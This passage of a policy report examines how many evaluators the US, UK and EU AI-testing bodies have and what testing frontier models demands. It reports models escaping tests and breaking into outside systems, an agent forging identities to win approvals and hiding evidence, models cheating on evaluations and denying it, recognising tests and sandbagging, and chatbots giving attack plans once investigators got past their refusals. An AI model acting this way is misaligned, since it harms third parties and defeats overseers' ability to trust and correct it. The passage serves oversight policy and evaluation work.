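
A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and the national authorities, and can formally alert the office to a model that seems to pose a risk across the EU. The Commission took applications until 14 September 2025, according to FCT's *Call experts for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and the panel first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. The law also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

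Outside experts can supply skills that the Commission cannot hire at its pay rates. But permanent or contract staff still have to decide what to ask the experts, manage their contracts and judge their work. Some of the 2027 recruits would be operations specialists, whose duties may include buying the experts' services.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has placed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks. All makers of these models must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

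Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them for violations up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also cut off a company's access to the EU market, according to AP.

These powers make a staff shortage more harmful. If CAISSI lacks testers, it examines fewer models and the public knows less about them. If the AI Office lacks staff, companies may also break the law without consequences, leaving those that paid to comply worse off than those that did not.

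The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. Some questions concerned security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received requests.

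The office also asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training data, which they had not published, and for a description of how they comply with EU copyright rules. If the two enforcement units had done nothing else, they would have had little more than two people per company, including lawyers and support staff. An unsatisfactory answer creates more work, because the office may then have to evaluate the model itself.

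With so few people, the Commission has to choose its priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit focused on AI risk, wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and to act early. She told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the first three to six months will probably "set the tone for years". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all the enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Both positions are reasonable, and a larger staff would reduce the need to choose between them.

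Some gaps are in the law itself, and more inspectors would not close them. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

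### The three bodies compared

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably 17 to 43 (2026 estimate) | About 250, 90 of them technical (August 2025); over 100 technical (October 2026) | About 145, 71 of them in the enforcement units (August 2026) |
| Budget | $10 million, plus $5 million a year from a loan (fiscal year 2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | €46.5 million in initial funding (reported in 2025) |
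| Legal powers over developers | None (November 2026) | None (May 2026) | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release (May 2026) | Voluntary, often before release (August 2026) | Compulsory where needed (since 2 August 2026) |
| Hiring route | Direct hire of U.S. citizens for up to four years; no open posts (September 2026) | Own selection process with a pay allowance; many roles open to most nationalities (August 2026) | EU citizens from a test database, on one-year contracts renewable up to six years (July 2026) |

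All three bodies pay far less than AI companies. The United States and the EU both have a citizenship rule and hire slowly. But only CAISI has stopped recruiting, stopped publishing most of its results and lost a director at least partly because he had worked at an AI company. The work doesn't require these limits, which come from recent U.S. government decisions.

CAISSI appears to be smaller than the British institute mainly because it has less money, rather than because its staff cost more. Dividing the British institute's £66 million budget by its 250 staff gives £264,000 each, or about $350,000, the same cost that the Institute for Progress assumed for a technical employee at CAISSI. The match is partly a coincidence, because the British headcount is a year older than the budget and includes many non-technical staff.

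Pay flexibility explains less of that gap, since the British maximum is close to the American cap. It probably matters more in Brussels, where Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales make it hard to recruit from industry. But the AI Office also has stricter language and citizenship rules than the British institute, so it is unclear how many more engineers higher salaries alone would attract.

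The British institute also knows its budget several years ahead, so it can promise recruits jobs that do not depend on next year's vote. CAISSI relied on an annual allocation and a loan that has ended, and the AI Office's new posts are conditional on a budget. The British institute's success may partly explain its funding. It tested Mythos in April, and six months later the government gave it another £120 million.

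Britain's institute has had steadier political backing than the American centre. Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and the Labour governments of Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham kept it and increased its funding. In the United States, a new administration changed the centre's purpose. Britain's advantage does not come from keeping one director, because the institute has replaced its director too.

Three cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, because the bodies differ in all of them and in their legal duties. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) examine a larger set of eight jurisdictions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, but warn that their sample is not representative of governments in general. They also assess legal force separately from resources, which is sensible because the British institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's enforcement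 units have staff in total, but none of those units' powers.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, find from public information on 24 countries that most have better-prepared institutions than technical evaluation and compliance checks. Weak testing capacity is therefore common, but the study does not show whether any of London's measures would fix it elsewhere. If CAISI copied the British pay allowance without a larger budget, it would have to employ fewer people.

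## What too few evaluators means for the oversight of advanced AI

The number of evaluators a government needs depends on how many models it wants to test and how much work each test takes. In pre-deployment testing, an outside party evaluates a model before its public release. Most of the labour goes into designing the tests, building a safe environment to run them in and interpreting the results.

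### What one test involves

Evaluators first need access to the model, which in the United States and Britain they negotiate with the developer. The two sides settle which version the evaluators will get, for how long, whether the developer will remove the model's safeguards, and who may see the results. Lawyers and managers do most of the negotiating.

The evaluators then decide which dangers to test for and what result would worry them. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts do this together, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A biologist knows what kind of help would make a real difference to an untrained person, and a measurement specialist knows how many times to ask each question and how to score the answers. Minor choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options, can change a result.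 Britain's AI Security Institute employs weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers, according to The New York Times.

Engineers next build the environment in which the model will work. For a cyberattack test, this is usually a small network of computers for the model to break into, cut off from real systems. Mistakes at this stage can hurt outsiders. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes four evaluations in which Claude models attacked real organisations. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests, and a faulty set-up gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. In one case the model tried eight times to abandon a broken task, then looked for another way to finish it and broke into a stranger's machine.

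The British institute also had an incident during a cyber test, when agents it had deliberately given internet access acted against real people in a few runs. In August 2026 it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to improve security, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October. A smaller centre would have had to choose between fixing its systems and continuing to test.

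Running the model takes skill too, because a poor result may only mean the testers used it badly. Staff also have to monitor the model during tests. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that researchers stopped one exercise with Anthropic's Mythos after about an hour. By then the model had created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and had tried to hide the evidence.

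Evaluators then read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, and write a report that the developer can use to fix problems and officials can use to make a decision. The report has to state which version they tested, how sure they are and what the result implies for the release.

| Step | Who does it | Are the skills rare? | Is a clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Lawyers, managers | No | Rarely |
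| Designing the test | Measurement specialists with experts in cyberattacks, biology or chemistry | Yes | When the design draws on intelligence about attackers or weapons |
| Building the environment | Software and security engineers | Only for high-risk tests | Only for classified tests |
| Running the model | Machine learning engineers | Yes | Only for classified tests |
| Reading transcripts | Subject experts and evaluators | Yes | When they compare results with classified information |
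| Writing the report | Senior evaluators | Yes | Often, because national security officials read it |

Tech Force fellows could help most with building the environments.

### How many models a small team can test

Suppose a government centre has 15 technical staff. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the team has 195 person-weeks of labour. Suppose also that it tests each model in five risk areas and that each area takes three people four weeks:

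5 areas × 3 people × 4 weeks = 60 person-weeks for each model

195 ÷ 60 = 3.25 models a quarter

The team can therefore test about three models a quarter if nobody falls ill, takes a holiday, trains a new colleague or answers a question from Congress. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Person-weeks available | Person-weeks per model | Models per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
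| As above | 195 | 60 | 3.3 |
| A third of the team's time goes on new tests, maintenance and other duties | 130 | 60 | 2.2 |
| Each area takes eight weeks | 195 | 120 | 1.6 |
| Two people spend two weeks on each area | 195 | 20 | 9.8 |
| The centre has 30 technical staff | 390 | 60 | 6.5 |

A manager short of staff will be tempted to choose the option in the fourth row, since cutting the work on each model triples the number of models tested. The count of completed evaluations would look better, but each evaluation would reveal less.

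Quarterly averages also don't show when models arrive. In the first row, one model occupies all 15 people for four weeks. If two developers submit models in the same week, the centre can test one properly, test both superficially, or ask one company to wait. The June order's voluntary procedure requires participating companies to give access for no more than 30 days, so a four-week wait for testers would leave at most two days for testing.

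Staff also cannot easily stand in for one another. If one of the three biology specialists resigns, the other two need six weeks to do the 12 person-weeks of work, and the biology results miss the 30-day window even if everyone else finishes early.

The British institute's record suggests that 60 person-weeks per model may be too low an estimate. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about four a quarter, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff, enough to test 19 models a quarter at 60 person-weeks each. The comparison is rough, because the team was smaller at the start and many of its members do research not tied to a particular model. But tests soon become outdated without new research, so some of that work should count towards the staff time needed for testing.

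### Why tests are getting harder

Evaluators can no longer judge many models by their answers alone, because companies now release them as agents that carry out long tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods check whether it booked the right flight, but it may have made a serious mistake along the way that shows up only in the full list of steps it took.

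Some agents get the right answer by cheating. The British institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the software that scored them. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either, since some wrote very little about the step in question.

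That leaves the record of their actions, which takes a long time to read. Even at half an hour per transcript, which is optimistic for an agent that worked for hours, one person would need about 238 hours, or nearly seven weeks, to read all 475 for one model. That is more than half of the labour the example above allows for an entire risk area. Reading a random tenth takes only a few days but can miss rare events. If a model misbehaved in ten of the 475 runs, someone who read 48 would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten.

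Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Anthropic has found that its models sometimes do this, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company said a model could deliberately underperform, for example to improve its chances of release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

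In December 2026 the British institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Considering this possibility does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. They have to build more realistic tests and compare versions with and without clues that the model is being tested. An accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

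Outside reviewers have similar doubts about the companies' own evidence. In October 2026 three researchers at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main reassurance, it will weaken as models improve, and evaluators will have to examine the safeguards and training themselves.

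Existing tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reported in May that the longest of the British institute's cyber tasks would take a human expert 12 hours, which was too short to show where the best models begin to fail. In February the institute had estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two newer models had since exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated rate, models that could complete 12-hour tasks would be able to complete tasks of about 70 hours a year later, and an expert would need nearly two working weeks to check that one such task can be solved.

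Better safeguards also add to evaluators' work. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is good for the public, but each test now takes much more of an expert's time.

### What a small government team can still do

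A GAO test shows that a few people can still learn something important. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get help with hypothetical attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators overcame some resistance from all four chatbots and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

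The testing took less than 48 hours in all, but checking the results took longer. The investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted outside experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. The companies sent written responses. GAO completed its report in October, several months after the tests, and released it in November.

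GAO needed no agreement with the companies because it tested products that anyone can use. Any government can do the same, and CAISSI could do it even if every developer withdrew from its agreements. But GAO could warn the public only about models already on sale. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later put the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them. OpenAI ran that test itself, so a government would have to repeat it before relying on the result.

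GAO acknowledged limits in the investigation's design. It ran one trial on each chatbot, too few to estimate how often an attempt would succeed, and it gave the chatbots different scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope.

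Anthropic's question matters most for policy, but investigators with general skills cannot easily answer it. Answering it requires an experiment that compares people who have a chatbot with similar people who have only a search engine, supervised by experts who can safely judge both groups' work. It takes few resources to show that a safeguard fails, but a government needs specialists to find out how much the failure matters.

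### What pending bills would require

Three proposals in Congress would turn some of this voluntary work into a legal duty. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three are still pending and will lapse in early January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks, but any bill would still need the president's signature.

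Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Suppose six developers each submit one model a quarter. At 60 person-weeks per model, the regulator would need 360 person-weeks a quarter, or 28 technical staff who do nothing else. If staff spend a third of their time on other duties, it would need 42. A regulator that starts with 15 would have to hire 27 more. That is fewer than the 34 posts NIST has already requested for its AI testing centre, although not all of those are for testers. An ordinary budget could cover the hiring, provided the regulator can find the people.

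When testing is voluntary and evaluators are busy, a model is released untested. If the law required approval before release, a regulator with too few evaluators would have to delay the model or approve it with hardly any examination. Companies would press hard against delay, so the regulator would probably approve too many models, and the public would take approval as proof of safety.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Placing four at each of six companies would take 24 evaluators, more than the whole team in the example. They would need enough experience to argue with the companies' researchers, and the government would have to rotate them so they did not grow too close to the companies. Especially strict restrictions on their stock and outside employers would shrink the pool of candidates further.

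Evaluators inside a company could do work that a pre-release test cannot. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for finding misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public. Companies use their most capable models internally for some time before releasing them. But periodic assessment would not save labour. If each review took 60 person-weeks, reviewing six companies twice a year would take 720 of the 780 person-weeks that a government team of 15 can work in a year.

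Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after the law passed. Hiring a specialist and obtaining a clearance can take nine months when done one after the other, so even if hiring began the day the law passed, recruits would have about nine months to learn the job and build the tests.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it might require fewer staff for routine checks, but the government could still have to defend a decision to block a model. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has called for the government to have the power to block releases, but the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic's draft would make that power extremely hard to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces their exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the draft is stronger than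 the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. The wording affects staffing because a regulator that must meet a high standard of proof needs more test runs, experts and time for each model it wants to block.

### What outsiders could do instead

Governments could leave much of the testing to independent groups such as METR, whose work shows that such groups can do it well when companies let them. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month period. That autumn METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks and interviews with employees, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

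That access gave METR grounds to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's internal report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

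Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate reason, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and state its main conclusions. But readers cannot check how METR reached those conclusions. METR takes donations rather than fees, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its other research. The Associated Press notes that companies can also limit that access or stop using an evaluator altogether.

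A government that relies on outside evaluators needs people who can read the unredacted evidence and judge whether the conclusions follow. That might take two or three experts in each field instead of a full testing team, but they would have to be senior and have a legal right to see the evidence.

Scale AI, a Tech Force partner that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, has made a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes, written by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models that recognised a question as risky usually answered it anyway.

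Under this arrangement, CAISSI does not have to employ the chemists who write the questions. The first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced in February 2025, a long time when models change every few months. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely used tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar approach at NIST, which since July has offered test data that developers cannot get elsewhere.

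The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says officials must analyse the results and make the decisions. For that, CAISSI needs a chemist who can judge whether 67% is alarming, a measurement specialist who can tell whether a question measures danger or only knowledge, and someone who can spot a test that favours one of the contractor's other customers.

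Governments can also use one another's evaluation tools. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute released parts of the software behind its evaluations, building on Inspect, a testing toolkit it had already published. These tools could save a small centre months of engineering, but its staff would still have to adapt the software to new models and make sure agents could not escape from it.

Governments could also license private auditors, as they do for company accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and collect fees from companies that chose to join. Developers now choose their own evaluators, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Neutral assignment would address that problem, but because joining would be voluntary,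 the companies that most need an audit could stay out.

The clearinghouse could work with a small staff. If accredited firms audited 20 models a year and the government repeated the audit of one risk area for five of them, the repeat audits would take 60 person-weeks, about 8% of what 15 people can do in a year. But the staff would have to recognise a bad audit, so they would need to be at least as good as the auditors, and the clearinghouse would be recruiting them from the same small pool as the firms it supervised.

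Even if federally funded research centres checked the NSA's classified tests, as the Federation of American Scientists also proposes, cleared officials would still make the final decision and would need enough technical knowledge to overrule an assessor.

The lightest option is private governance, in which companies set and enforce their own rules. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The companies understand their models better than anyone, and they can change a safety rule faster than Congress can change a law.

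AI companies can also change their safety policies when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has updated the thresholds in its policy for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Calvin criticises another change, which he says dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. To settle the argument, an official would need to be an evaluator who could understand both versions of the policy and the test results behind them.

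AI can take over some of the work of reading transcripts and attacking safeguards. The British institute uses a language model to look for cheating in transcripts and has people review what it finds. If such a monitor flagged 48 of the 475 transcripts in the earlier example, and an evaluator read those and another 48 chosen at random, the reading would take about 48 hours instead of 238. Automated tools already help to break safeguards too. According to The New York Times, the institute's testers used a program that sent one chatbot thousands of prompts until its safeguards failed.

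The AI Security Institute had to improve its monitor several times and check it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It still describes its results as a minimum because the monitor may miss some attempts. People therefore have to keep reading transcripts to know how well the monitor works. The monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if the same company made both. AI probably saves more evaluator time than any other substitute, but it saves the most for evaluators who could have done the work themselves.

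### Whether headcount is the real limit

Some observers think more evaluators would achieve little without access to models, legal powers and permission to publish. Britain offers good evidence for this. Its institute has more than 100 technical staff, far more than its American counterpart, but in September 2026 it wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Around the same time, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a U.S. review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

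In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access by agreement can end without warning, and a government cannot make up for losing it by hiring more staff.

The American centre, by contrast, has better access to American developers but few staff, and it has published little since June. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays if the largest companies also run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that government officials can act on what they find, but the centre has no power to do so.

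The benefit of hiring more evaluators depends on how many models developers offer for testing and how many results officials allow the centre to publish. Suppose developers offer six models a quarter, the staff can test three, and officials allow the centre to publish results for one. Doubling the staff would double the number of models tested, which would help officials and developers, but the public would still see one report. If developers offered only two models, the extra staff would have none to test.

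On this reasoning, the ban on publishing limits what the American public learns more than the number of evaluators does. Officials who can see confidential results are probably limited more by the small size of the team, because the centre has agreements with most leading developers but can test only a few models at once. The European AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, but its problem is having enough people to use them.

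Authority can also change faster than staffing. A Commerce secretary could let the centre publish again in a day, and a successor could reverse the decision as quickly, but a trained team takes a year or more to build. If Congress passed an approval law before the regulator had hired, the shortage of evaluators would immediately become the main limit on releases. The bills would work better if Congress funded recruitment first and started the approval duty once the regulator had enough people to carry it out.
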